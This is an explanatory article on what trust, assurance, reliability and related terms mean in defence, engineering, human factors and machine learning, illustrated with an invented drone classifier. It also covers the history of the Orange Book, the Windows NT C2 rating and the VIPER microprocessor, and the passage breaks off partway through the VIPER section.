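# What Trust, Assurance and Reliability Mean in Defence, Engineering and Machine Learning

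## What four fields mean by trust, assurance and reliability

Trust, assurance and reliability are words for how far people can depend on machines, and on what grounds. Engineers apply them to brakes and autopilots, psychologists to the pilots who watch the autopilot, armed forces to weapons and drones, and computer scientists to programs that learn from data. Each field has given these ordinary words its own technical senses. So when a contract, a law or an advertisement describes a system as "trusted" or "reliable", the writer and the person who depends on the system may understand the word differently. Disputes over such words range from those about the "trusted" computers that the US Department of Defense evaluated in the 1980s to the department's 2026 court fight with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

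Most discussion of trust, assurance and reliability comes from four fields. Defence autonomy programmes buy machines that choose some of their own actions, such as drones and unmanned vehicles. Safety-critical engineering covers aircraft controls, railway signals, reactor protection and anything else whose failure can kill. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, operate and depend on machines. Machine learning produces programs by fitting them to examples rather than writing out the rules by hand.

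An invented example, with invented figures here and below, shows how the four fields differ. A small drone with a camera flies over a road for two hours. A trained image classifier on board labels each vehicle as a tank, a truck or a car, and an analyst on the ground reads the labels and decides what to report. The engineer wants to know how often the drone will crash. The machine learning researcher counts correct labels, the human-factors researcher watches what the analyst does with them, and an officer has to decide whether a brigade may use the drone. Any of the four might write "the drone is reliable" in a report, but each would be stating a different fact.

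### Reliability, accuracy and confidence

Engineers have the most precise definition of reliability. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval, under given conditions. The symbol is R(t) for an interval from zero to t. The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, the environment and the maintenance. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete without a time interval and a set of conditions.

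Suppose the drone's motors, battery and radio fail at a constant rate λ per flying hour. A drone that has already flown fifty hours is then exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as a new one. In any short stretch of time the surviving fleet shrinks in proportion to its own size, and the function that starts at 1 and shrinks in that way is

R(t) = e^(-λt)

with an average life of 1/λ. Take λ = 0.01 failures per hour, which makes the average life 100 hours. For a two-hour sortie R(2) = e^(-0.02), or about 0.98, so one sortie in fifty ends in a failure. For ten sorties in a row R(20) is about 0.82. For 100 hours R(100) = e^(-1), about 0.37. A buyer who hears "mean time to failure: 100 hours" may picture drones that last about 100 hours, yet 63 percent of them will have failed by then, and half by hour 69.

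The formula assumes a constant failure rate. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains that this assumption suits the long middle period of a product's life, after the early failures from bad parts and before wear-out. It suits the classifier much less well. Software does not wear out, and a classifier with fixed settings will ordinarily give the same image the same label each time. It gets a certain set of images wrong, so its error rate in service depends on how often it encounters such images on the road.

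Machine learning researchers therefore measure accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that the program did not see in training. If the drone's classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, its accuracy is 95 percent. That figure does not specify an operating time, and the "given conditions" are whatever appeared in the images that somebody collected. The chance of a sortie with no wrong label also falls as the drone passes more vehicles. If it passes forty, and each label has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance of an error-free sortie is 0.95 to the fortieth power, or about 13 percent, even though the same drone is 98 percent reliable in the engineer's sense. The errors may not be independent, however. If they cluster in snow, summer sorties will have almost no wrong labels and January sorties will have many, with the same 95 percent accuracy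 on the test set.

In machine learning, "reliable" can also mean that a program gives the same answer when asked the same question again. This matters for language models, whose output can vary from run to run. The International Organization for Standardization and the IEC include both this looser sense and a stricter one in their vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022). For systems, it defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For cybersecurity, it defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", which doesn't specify a time or conditions and gives no quantity to calculate.

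A classifier usually attaches a confidence to each label, such as "truck, 0.90". Its confidence is calibrated if about 90 percent of the labels that carry 0.90 are right, and likewise for other values. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier is calibrated. Suppose the drone's classifier puts 0.99 on 8,000 of the test images and gets 97 percent of those right, and puts 0.90 on the other 2,000 and gets 87 percent right. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent, but its confidence is too high by two percentage points on the large group and three on the small one. The weighted average of these gaps, 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.022, is a common measure of miscalibration. A classifier that put 0.95 on every label and was right 95 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the analyst guess which labels to check.

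### Safety is a different property

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Engineers often define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, because no system that moves is free of all risk.

The drone can be reliable but unsafe. Its classifier can label objects only as tanks, trucks or cars. The requirement didn't include ambulances, so the drone labels them as trucks on every sortie, even though no part is faulty and it fully meets its requirement. If a gun crew treats "truck" as a reason to fire, this could get medics killed. Zhao (2026) makes a similar point about vehicles in *此安全非彼安全*: a perception system with no random hardware fault can still create a safety risk because its performance is limited. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that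 arise when nothing has broken.

The same airframe could instead have a very sensitive self-test. The aircraft would stay on the ground if its battery voltage fluctuated at all, and would glide down into a fenced field if the test detected any possible fault in the air. It would never hurt anyone, but it would complete only three sorties in ten, a reliability of 0.3 per sortie, which would make it nearly worthless for reconnaissance.

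That works only because a drone in a fenced field is harmless. For an airliner at cruising height, losing the flight controls is itself the accident, so reliability becomes a large part of safety. This may be why people who come from aviation switch between the two words more easily than others. Even the nervous drone that stays on the ground is no longer harmless if a convoy is waiting for its warning about the road ahead.

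Security is protection against people who mean harm. Zhao follows the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in saying that safety concerns what the system may do to its environment, while security concerns what the environment may do to the system. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Zhao argues that Chinese engineers should adopt a separate word for security.

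Robustness is a related term with its own ambiguity. ISO/IEC defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The wording comes from an earlier AI standard, which said "any circumstances". The change was sensible, since no machine performs equally well in all circumstances, but readers must now find out which circumstances a speaker means. A structural engineer may mean gusts and heat, while a machine learning researcher may mean photographs from another country, or a sticker that an enemy has designed to make a model classify a tank as a car.

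### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

An engineer has two separate checks to make on the drone. Verification checks it against a specification, and validation checks it against the user's need. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's laboratory, puts these as two questions: did we build the thing right, and did we build the right thing?

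If the specification demands 95 percent correct labels in daylight from 300 metres, a test team can verify the drone by flying it under those conditions and counting the correct labels. If the drone passes but the vehicles the analysts care about move at dusk, verification has succeeded but validation has failed. The missing ambulance is also a validation failure. Formal verification, the most demanding kind of verification, is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a written specification. Such a proof is not evidence that the specification captured what anybody needed.

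Machine learning researchers use the word "validation" differently. They commonly split their examples into three sets. The program learns from the training set. The researchers use the validation set to choose among versions of the program, for instance to decide how long to train, and keep the test set for a final measurement. A "validation accuracy" of 95 percent is therefore measured during tuning, without involving users.

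It is also likely to overstate the program's accuracy. Suppose a team trains fifty versions of the classifier, each truly 90 percent accurate, scores them on 1,000 validation images, and keeps the one with the highest score. Chance alone moves each score up or down by about one percentage point. If the versions err independently, the highest score will be around 92 percent. The two extra points are luck and will disappear on a fresh test set. The underlying problem is using the same data to train and to test, which Dstl compares to giving a student the exam paper with the answers. The guide adds that test data must still resemble the training data, because otherwise the test is like giving a student of French an exam in art history.

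Ordinary verification is also awkward for learned programs. In a conventional system, as Dstl describes it, engineers break a broad intention down into precise low-level requirements, test those, and use the results to argue that the whole system does what was intended. A classifier lacks this full set of written requirements. Its training images express part of what is required, such as "pictures like this are trucks", and the rest is unwritten. A test team can easily count wrong labels, but it will struggle to show that a given part of the network meets a given line of the specification, because that line may not exist.

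### Trust belongs to a person

Trust concerns the analyst, whereas everything up to this point has concerned the machine and its paperwork. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that human-factors researchers still treat as a landmark, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automatic agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. By this definition, an analyst has no need to trust the drone's labels if they can see the road from the window or lose nothing when the labels are wrong.

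Not everyone accepts that definition. Roger Mayer and two colleagues, whose 1995 definition was the most cited of its day, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Other researchers used the word for the behaviour itself. Lee and See connect these concepts using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. The analyst reads that the classifier scored 95 percent (a belief), comes to feel that she can depend on it (trust), decides to pass its labels on unchecked (an intention), and then does so (reliance).

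Any link in the chain can fail. With forty vehicles on the screen, the analyst may pass on labels she distrusts because she has no time to check them or because her commander has told her to. On a quiet afternoon, she may trust the drone and still check every label, since a glance takes two seconds. Usage logs measure reliance and questionnaires try to measure trust, and inferring one from the other is risky. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped users judge how reliable the system was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

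The standard terms for relying on automation too much and too little are misuse and disuse. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit. More trust would have helped in the mills but done harm on the ship, which is the main reason human-factors researchers are wary of "increasing trust" as a goal. They aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is called distrust.

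A person's trust can match a machine's average capability and still be wrong in particular conditions. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment or to the machine as a whole. Suppose the drone's classifier is 95 percent accurate by day and 60 percent accurate at dusk, and a quarter of the vehicles pass at dusk. Its overall accuracy is just over 86 percent. An analyst who expects it to be right about 86 percent of the time has the average right, but she trusts it too little by day and far too much at dusk.

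"Calibrated" has two meanings here. The classifier's confidence is calibrated when predictions it scores at 0.90 are correct nine times in ten, and the analyst's trust is calibrated when it matches the classifier's abilities. Calibrated confidence scores should help the analyst calibrate her trust, but she may ignore them, or nobody may have told her what they mean.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation has done. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers meant it for. If the manufacturer designed the drone to count traffic and the brigade uses it to pick targets, its record may still look excellent even though its purpose no longer matches its use. Trust based on only one of the three tends to be fragile, so a good test score alone is a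 weak basis for trust.

In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. This is only one experiment, but it is some evidence against assuming that suspicious operators are more vigilant.

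Telling people how reliable a system is also affects how much they trust and rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 defence study of a combat identification aid, a device that helps soldiers tell friend from foe. Participants who did not know how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it less than those who did. The reviewers read this as support for appropriate reliance. But lower reliance is a mistake only if the aid deserved more, so higher trust and reliance among informed participants do not by themselves show that their trust was better calibrated.

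Calibration can also lapse. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine what happens when a developer updates a model that people already use. Over months, users have learned when to believe the model and where it makes mistakes. After the update, the same input may give a different output, so what they learned may no longer apply. The drone's new classifier might score 97 percent instead of 95 and still leave the analyst worse off for a while if its errors have moved from vans, which she knew to check, to fuel tankers.

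Researchers outside human factors often don't make these distinctions. Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, reviewed research on language models in software engineering and found that only a small fraction of the studies defined trust, and that writers often used trust, distrust and trustworthiness interchangeably. Specialists disagree too. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and one early study defined calibration as a relation between the user's *reliance* and the system's reliability, which leaves out trust as an attitude.

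### Four uses of "assurance"

"Assurance" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because in everyday English it can mean either a promise or a feeling of confidence. The Pentagon's Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) defines it as "confidence in something". Technical uses differ on whose confidence is meant, what it is confidence in, and what evidence it rests on.

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper from a US defence research institute, describes assurance as a state that the responsible authority reaches when it has enough justified confidence in a system's trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. The same drone could be assured for counting vehicles on a training range but not for choosing targets. An officer who approves it because a demonstration was impressive does not have justified confidence.

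Dstl uses "assurance" for the case presented to the authority rather than for the authority's own confidence. For Dstl, assurance provides "a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm". Engineers call this an assurance case when it is written as a structured argument with evidence, or a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Evidence about the process describes how the developers worked, with proof that they did work that way. Evidence about the product comes from tests and trials of the finished drone. Dstl also wants assessors to look for evidence against the system, and suspects that a team which finds none has not looked hard enough. It states that assurance guarantees nothing. The word "compelling" is still risky, because a bad argument can also persuade a reader.

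Human-machine interaction research uses "assurance" differently from both of them. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. Israelsen's working example is an unmanned ground vehicle that tries to escape a pursuer along a network of roads, with a human operator in charge. When the vehicle reports its chance of escape, that is an assurance, and so is a message that the mission is going badly. Israelsen's aim is to help users trust appropriately, but the definition doesn't require an assurance to be truthful. If the drone displayed "99% certain" beside every label for no reason, and the analyst believed it, the display would be an assurance in Israelsen's sense, but it would give Tate's authority no justified confidence.

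DO-178C, the document that the aviation industry uses for airborne software, grades software from A to E by how bad the consequences of a failure could be. Engineers commonly call these grades design assurance levels. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and Level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much work the developers must do and document: 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. The work consists of reviews, tests and analyses, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must carry out more of the checks.

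A design assurance level sets how rigorously software must be developed. DO-178C itself warns that developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate for that software. The two are easily confused because aircraft systems do have failure-rate targets. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, conventionally no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers calculate such figures from the known failure rates of pumps, wires and sensors. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, treats probability terms and development assurance methods under separate headings. *DO-178C Guidance*, from the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, correctly explains that the levels determine the rigour of development, but its table lists a failure rate beside each level. Those rates are targets for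 failures of the aircraft's systems, but a reader could take the table to mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Nobody has measured such a rate for the software, and no practicable amount of testing could show it.

The extra objectives probably justify more confidence in the software, even though they do not give a numerical probability of failure. Software fails because of design faults, so the more thoroughly people have looked for them, the better their grounds for believing that no dangerous one remains. That belief bears on the chance of failure, but it is a judgement about the developers' work, and it could be wrong about any given program.

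IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, adds to the confusion because its levels do have numerical targets. It has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. For a safety function that runs continuously, level 4 corresponds to a target between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours. The target applies to the whole function, from sensor to actuator. For the software within that function, the standard recommends design and testing techniques for each level, much as DO-178C does. "Level 3 software" therefore means software developed using the methods for level 3, and does not imply a measured failure rate.

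All four uses could come up in one meeting about the drone. If the officer asks whether it is assured, the contractor might produce a case, the interface designer might point to the confidence display, and the avionics engineer might reply "Level C", because each understands the question differently.

### Trustworthy and trusted

A trustworthy system deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Lee and See use "trustworthiness" as another name for the automation's capability, which trust should match. JFAC makes a sound distinction between deserving trust and giving it, though it coined an ugly word for the latter, "trustwillingness".

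Standards writers needed a definition that auditors could use, so the ISO/IEC vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It gives fifteen characteristics as examples, including accountability, accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety, security, transparency and usability. Which ones apply depends on the context, and trustworthiness can describe organisations and data as well as products. Ferrario and Hatherley draw a similar definition from European law, in which an AI system counts as trustworthy in a given use if it keeps meeting explicit requirements set in advance.

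Such definitions make trustworthiness checkable, and they make it depend on who holds the expectations. The brigade expects fast labels from the drone, while the medics expect not to be shot at. A drone could verifiably meet the first expectation, and if nobody had written down the second, auditors would not notice the omission. Tate's test is more demanding. It requires that a system dependably does well what its makers intend, dependably avoids undesirable actions, and is one that its human partners will dependably use correctly. Getting the ambulance shot at would be an undesirable action even if no requirement mentioned it.

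The ISO/IEC definition also differs from Tate's because it includes the word "verifiable". If a drone's classifier would never mislabel an ambulance but its makers cannot show this, Tate would call the drone trustworthy but not yet assured. Under the ISO/IEC definition it is not trustworthy, because nobody can verify that it meets the expectation.

In computer security, a "trusted" component is one that the system relies on to enforce its security policy, so its failure can break the policy. Calling a component "trusted" therefore identifies a risk rather than praising the component. If the drone's encryption chip is "trusted" in this sense, the enemy should attack it first, and the owners should examine it most carefully. Elsewhere, "trusted" often just means "approved" or "believed in".

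### The words by field

| Word | Defence autonomy programmes | Safety-critical engineering | Human factors | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Completing missions without failure | Probability of performing as required for a stated time in stated conditions | The automation's record, which trust ought to reflect | Success rate on a test, or consistency across repeated runs |
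| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable harm, including to bystanders | Freedom from unacceptable harm under defined conditions | Freedom from harm when person and machine work together | Often, avoidance of harmful outputs or behaviour |
| Trust | An operator's or commander's confidence; sometimes just approval | Seldom a technical term | An attitude, distinct from the behaviour of reliance | Often undefined, or a synonym for trustworthiness |
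| Calibrated | Of trust: matching the system's trustworthiness | Of instruments: agreeing with a reference | Of trust: matching what the system can do | Of stated confidence: matching how often the model is right |
| Assurance | An authority's justified confidence (Tate) or a compelling case (Dstl) | Work and evidence that justify confidence; also a level of rigour | Anything about a system that shifts a user's trust (Israelsen) | No settled meaning |
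| Verification | Checking against the specification | The same, sometimes by mathematical proof | Borrowed from engineering | Checking outputs or test questions; sometimes proof about a network |
| Validation | Checking against the user's need | The same | Trials with real users; also, showing that a questionnaire measures what it should | Tuning a model on held-out data |
| Trustworthy | Dependable in use, human partners included (Tate) | Verifiably able to meet expectations (ISO/IEC) | Capable enough to deserve trust | A heading for properties such as robustness, privacy and fairness |
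| Robustness | Working despite weather, damage or an enemy | Keeping up performance under a variety of circumstances | A basis for an operator's trust | Holding up on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs |

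## "Trusted" computers: the Pentagon's Orange Book and Windows NT

In the 1960s the US armed forces began to share large computers among many people at remote terminals. One user might hold a Top Secret clearance and the next only a Secret one, and the computer had to keep the first user's files from the second. A Defense Science Board task force began studying the problem in 1967. More studies and prototypes followed, and in August 1983 the Pentagon's Computer Security Center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. The Department of Defense (1985) revised them two years later and made them mandatory for its agencies. People called them the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover.

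The Orange Book graded commercial computer systems, mainly operating systems, on a scale that buyers could write into contracts and manufacturers could design for. It covered security features and assurance, which here meant evidence that the features worked. The Pentagon thought it was paying high prices for secure computers because so few people bought them, and hoped that a common standard would enlarge the market.

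### The trusted computing base

A 1972 study for the Air Force by James P. Anderson's consulting firm introduced the central idea, a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a user or program to access data. The monitor must be tamperproof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

Most commercial operating systems were far too big to meet the last condition, so the Orange Book adopted a looser term, the trusted computing base (TCB), for all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. The TCB may be a small kernel in a specialised machine or the whole operating system in an ordinary one. It includes the code that checks passwords, since a bug there may let anyone log in. It normally excludes a word processor, where a bug may ruin a document but should not let anyone read a forbidden file.

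The Department of Defense advised designers to keep the TCB as simple as they could, because confidence in it falls as its code grows. Good design therefore means trusting as little of the system as possible.

In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2020) illustrates this security sense of "trusted" with an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) who sells secret keys to a Chinese diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is "trusted but not trustworthy", because the agency's security depends on the employee, who is breaking it. Following the NSA's usage, Anderson reserves "trustworthy" for a component that won't fail. He adds that in companies a "trusted system" may be one that won't get a manager fired if somebody hacks it.

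The Orange Book uses "trusted" in more than one sense. Its glossary defines a "trusted computer system" as one with sufficient safeguards to process a range of classified information at the same time, which is a favourable judgement. Its preface offers buyers a way to measure the "degree of trust" they can place in a system. The text therefore gives some support to readers who took "trusted" as praise.

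### The classes from D to A1

| Class | Features it adds | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | None; the system failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Passwords; users can limit who reads their files | Tests that the features work and have no obvious way round them |
| C2 | A separate identity for each user, an audit log, and clearing of old data before anyone reuses the storage | A search for obvious flaws in the separation of users and the protection of logs and passwords |
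| B1 | Sensitivity labels, and access rules that users cannot waive | A statement of the security policy model; expert analysis of design and code; removal of the flaws found |
| B2 | Labels on all resources, including devices; a secure path for logging in | A formal policy model; a search for hidden leaks; relative resistance to penetration |
| B3 | Alerts to a security administrator; secure recovery after a failure | A TCB stripped of inessential code and small enough to analyse; high resistance to penetration |
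| A1 | None | Formal specification of the design, and formal verification of it against the policy model |

A system at A1, the highest grade, has the same features as a B3 system, but there are better grounds for believing that they work correctly. The formal verification required for A1 covers only the design. The criteria left verification of the source code to a future class "beyond" A1.

The biggest change for users came between divisions C and B. In division C, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Suppose a colonel runs a calendar program that somebody has secretly altered. The program has the colonel's permissions, so it can copy a Top Secret plan into a file that a spy with a Secret clearance can open. A C2 system may log the copying but will not prevent it. In division B, every file and running program has a label showing its security level. A program may read only files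 at its own level or below, and write only to files at its own level or above. The altered calendar, running at Top Secret, therefore cannot write to the Secret file.

Some legitimate programs have to break the rule on writing. For instance, a program that releases a declassified document must move text from a higher level to a lower one. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who developed the mathematical model behind these rules, called such programs "trusted subjects". They are "trusted" because the rule does not bind them, and a faulty one can leak information that the rule would have kept at the higher level.

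Secrets can also leak through covert channels, in which one program signals to another through side effects such as filling up a disk. The Orange Book treats a rate above 100 bits per second as high and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would leak in under three minutes at 100 bits per second and in about four and a half hours at 1 bit per second, so even a highly rated system could leak a page overnight.

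The amount of testing also grew with the grade. For division C, the guidelines' minimum was two testers, twenty hours of hands-on work in total, and five attacks devised by the testers. For division A, it was three testers, fifty hours each, and twenty-five attacks. Testers could exceed these minimums, but a C2 rating could be a modest claim because it required so little testing.

### What the NSA evaluated

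Windows NT was Microsoft's operating system for offices and servers. The NSA's National Computer Security Center rated it C2 on July 31, 1995. Microsoft's *Availability of C2 Security Compliant Windows NT* (1996) identifies the rated product as version 3.5 with Service Pack 3, a set of corrections. Microsoft had released version 3.51 two months before the rating.

The rating also assumed particular hardware. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), an article from the trade paper *Government Computer News*, cites Kenneth Moss, who led Microsoft's C2 team, as saying that the evaluators used two Compaq ProLiant computers with disabled floppy drives. On a PC with a working floppy drive, anyone who could start the machine from a floppy disk could read the hard drive without running Windows NT. At a conference that spring, consultant Robert Wainright did this in front of dozens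 of people, reading, copying and deleting protected files without leaving a trace.

Under the Orange Book, the TCB includes the hardware, so a PC with a working floppy drive was a different system from the one that earned the rating. The NSA told the paper that no system could receive C2 unless the operating system and its host hardware prevented unauthorised starts from a floppy. Moss replied that administrators had to control access to the drive, the power switch and the case. Both statements are consistent with the rating, but a buyer could not make sense of them without knowing that the rated system's floppy drives were disabled.

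The 1995 rating did not cover networking. *C2 Security*, a page from Microsoft's resource kit for NT 4.0, explains that the rating applied to the base operating system, and that evaluators were still examining networking against the "Red Book", a companion volume for networks. This is good evidence because Microsoft had an incentive to claim wider coverage. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* says the company also left out some other components to save time, and maintains that they would have passed.

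Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) reports that NT 4.0 achieved a C2 rating on December 2, 1999, on a network as well as on a stand-alone machine. NT 4.0 had been on sale since 1996, and its successor, Windows 2000, came out less than three months after the rating.

### How Microsoft sold the rating and how buyers read it

Microsoft promoted the 1995 rating beyond government. In its notice to customers, the company suggested that any organisation with sensitive business data might need C2 features. It also described buying the rated components as only a first step towards a secure installation.

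Microsoft's later publicity was less careful. In April 1999, NT 4.0 received a British rating, E3/F-C2, that the company considered roughly equivalent to C2. Microsoft's press release, *ITSEC Rating Confirms Security of Windows NT 4.0* (1999), described this as "widely accepted as the highest security evaluation" open to a general-purpose operating system. Microsoft used much the same words about C2 that December. However, the Orange Book has four classes above C2, and Honeywell's Multics, a general-purpose system, had earned one of them, B2, in 1985. The claim is defensible only if "general-purpose" meant something like "mass-market".

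The best evidence of what a buyer understood comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which ran Pentagon networks. DISA had hired a firm called I-NET to review NT 3.5, and in June 1995 the firm concluded that the floppy problem made NT "incapable of providing the required C2 security features". DISA still planned to put NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes. Its chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, told the reporters she did not know of I-NET's conclusions. "We look to NSA for authority on these matters," she said, "and they have just certified Windows NT as a C2 system."

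The NSA had not certified Windows NT in the Orange Book's sense. The Department of Defense distinguished evaluation, which graded a product regardless of where it would be used, from certification, which judged a whole system in its actual setting. An accrediting official then had to approve the system. League was citing a grade for the base operating system on two modified computers as authority for thousands of networked ones.

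A C2 rating also did not establish whether people with different clearances could safely share a machine. Separate Pentagon guidance based the required class on the gap between the least-cleared user and the most sensitive data. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) gives the example of a B3 system, which could hold Confidential, Secret and Top Secret material together. NT had no sensitivity labels, so it could not enforce separation between these levels. This mattered less where all users held the same clearance, as they presumably did on the dedicated Top Secret network that served the Joint Chiefs of Staff and already used NT.

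### Whether the word did the harm

Defenders of the criteria can point out that the Orange Book states their limits openly. It says that an evaluation does not approve a system for any particular use. It also says that no test of something as complex as a computer can be exhaustive, so a later attack might succeed. For that reason, it keeps systems with added-on security in the lower classes. Microsoft's support staff likewise wrote that "no operating system is ever C2 certified". The company's administrators' guide, *Evaluation versus Certification*, lists "the Marine guards standing at the front door" as part of a good certification plan.

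The criteria probably improved commercial software too. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* describes NT Server as designed "from the ground up" to meet C2. This was advertising, but NT Server did have individual logins, file permissions and audit logs, while Windows 95, Microsoft's consumer system of the same period, had no file permissions. Anderson writes that the billions governments spent on automating military security helped to develop the access controls in today's phones and laptops.

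Anderson is much harsher about the evaluations. They could take two or three years, so rated products were always obsolete, and the market stayed small and prices high. The British rating came from a European scheme in which the vendor arranged the evaluation, and he says vendors began to look for the most lenient laboratory. Stricter vocabulary would not have sped up the evaluations or made the laboratories more rigorous.

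The word "trusted" seems to have caused little of the false confidence in NT. League used "certified", and Microsoft's publicity relied on "C2" and "highest". "Certified" did more damage, because it suggested that someone had already judged NT fit for use on DISA's network. But even the accurate phrase "evaluated at C2" was easy to repeat without its conditions, and it would have misled a buyer who did not ask which version had been evaluated, on which hardware, and whether it was on a network.

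The Pentagon also bought close to 100,000 copies of NT in the three years before the rating, so the rating cannot have prompted those purchases, although some buyers may have expected it. The official who approved the installations either did not receive or did not take in a report that DISA had paid for. That was a management failure, which could have happened under any terminology.

The evidence about buyers is thin because it comes mainly from one official's remarks to one newspaper. Several of the newspaper's industry sources worked for companies that sold protection against the floppy attack, and the article describes a demonstration rather than a real theft. Still, the article shows that a senior official treated the grade as a reason not to look further.

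### From trusted computers to trusted suppliers

The Pentagon cancelled the Orange Book in October 2002 through its *Information Assurance* (2002). By then an international scheme, the Common Criteria, was taking over product evaluation. Defence policy still used the word "trusted", but increasingly to describe where a component came from.

The main document is Instruction 5200.44, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2012). Its purpose is to reduce the risk that foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile parties will sabotage or subvert military systems, or that weaknesses in design will impair them. Engineers must first work out which functions a mission depends on and which components deliver or protect them. Intelligence analysts then examine the suppliers of those components. Chips custom-made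 for military use must come from a "trusted supplier", one that the Defense Microelectronics Activity has accredited and reviews every year.

A "critical component" in this instruction is close to what the Orange Book calls trusted, because its failure can defeat the mission. In "trusted supplier", however, the word means approved. Suppose an accredited factory makes the encryption chip for a surveillance drone exactly as designed. Any mistake in the design will also be in the chip, even though the supplier is approved. The instruction therefore also calls for secure design and rigorous testing, which the phrase "trusted supplier" does not convey.

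The 2024 reissue of the Department of Defense's instruction, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks*, defines the key terms more explicitly. "Trusted systems and networks" are those whose critical parts are acceptably protected against intentional, malicious insertion. "Assurance" is confidence that a system works only as intended and is free of known vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. Read literally, these definitions allow a network with many known, accidental vulnerabilities to be trusted but not assured.

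The reissue also widened the definition of supply chain risk, from the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system (2012) to the risk that "any person" might (2024). That person need not be foreign or an enemy. The change matters to American companies too, since the Pentagon designated one, Anthropic, a supply chain risk in 2026.

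## The VIPER chip: a dispute over what "proved" means

The Orange Book required mathematical proof only at its highest grade, A1. In Britain the strongest demand for proof came from people worried about safety rather than secrecy. In 1986 a council that advised the Cabinet Office suggested that proof should eventually be compulsory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. By then a team at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, was working on VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a microprocessor that it meant to prove correct.

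The three designers, John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott, had good reasons to distrust ordinary chips. Cullyer complained in *Hardware integrity* that manufacturers documented their chips imprecisely and altered popular ones while still selling them. Testing could not make up for this. Kershaw (1987) estimated in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that exhaustively testing even the simplest microprocessor would take billions of years.

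VIPER was therefore very simple. It could add and subtract but had no instruction for multiplying, and outside devices could not interrupt a running program. If a sum was too large to store, VIPER stopped and signalled an error so that a backup could take over, whereas an ordinary chip sets a warning flag and carries on.

### Four levels and the links between them

The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail. For an instruction that adds a number from memory to one already in the chip, the top-level specification gives the contents of the memory and of the chip's internal registers before and after, as if everything happened in one step. The major-state machine divides the work into phases, such as fetching the instruction, reading the memory and doing the sum. The block model shows the chip's main parts, including the arithmetic unit, and the signals that pass between them at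 each clock tick. The gate-level design lists the individual logic gates in enough detail for automated equipment to make the chip.

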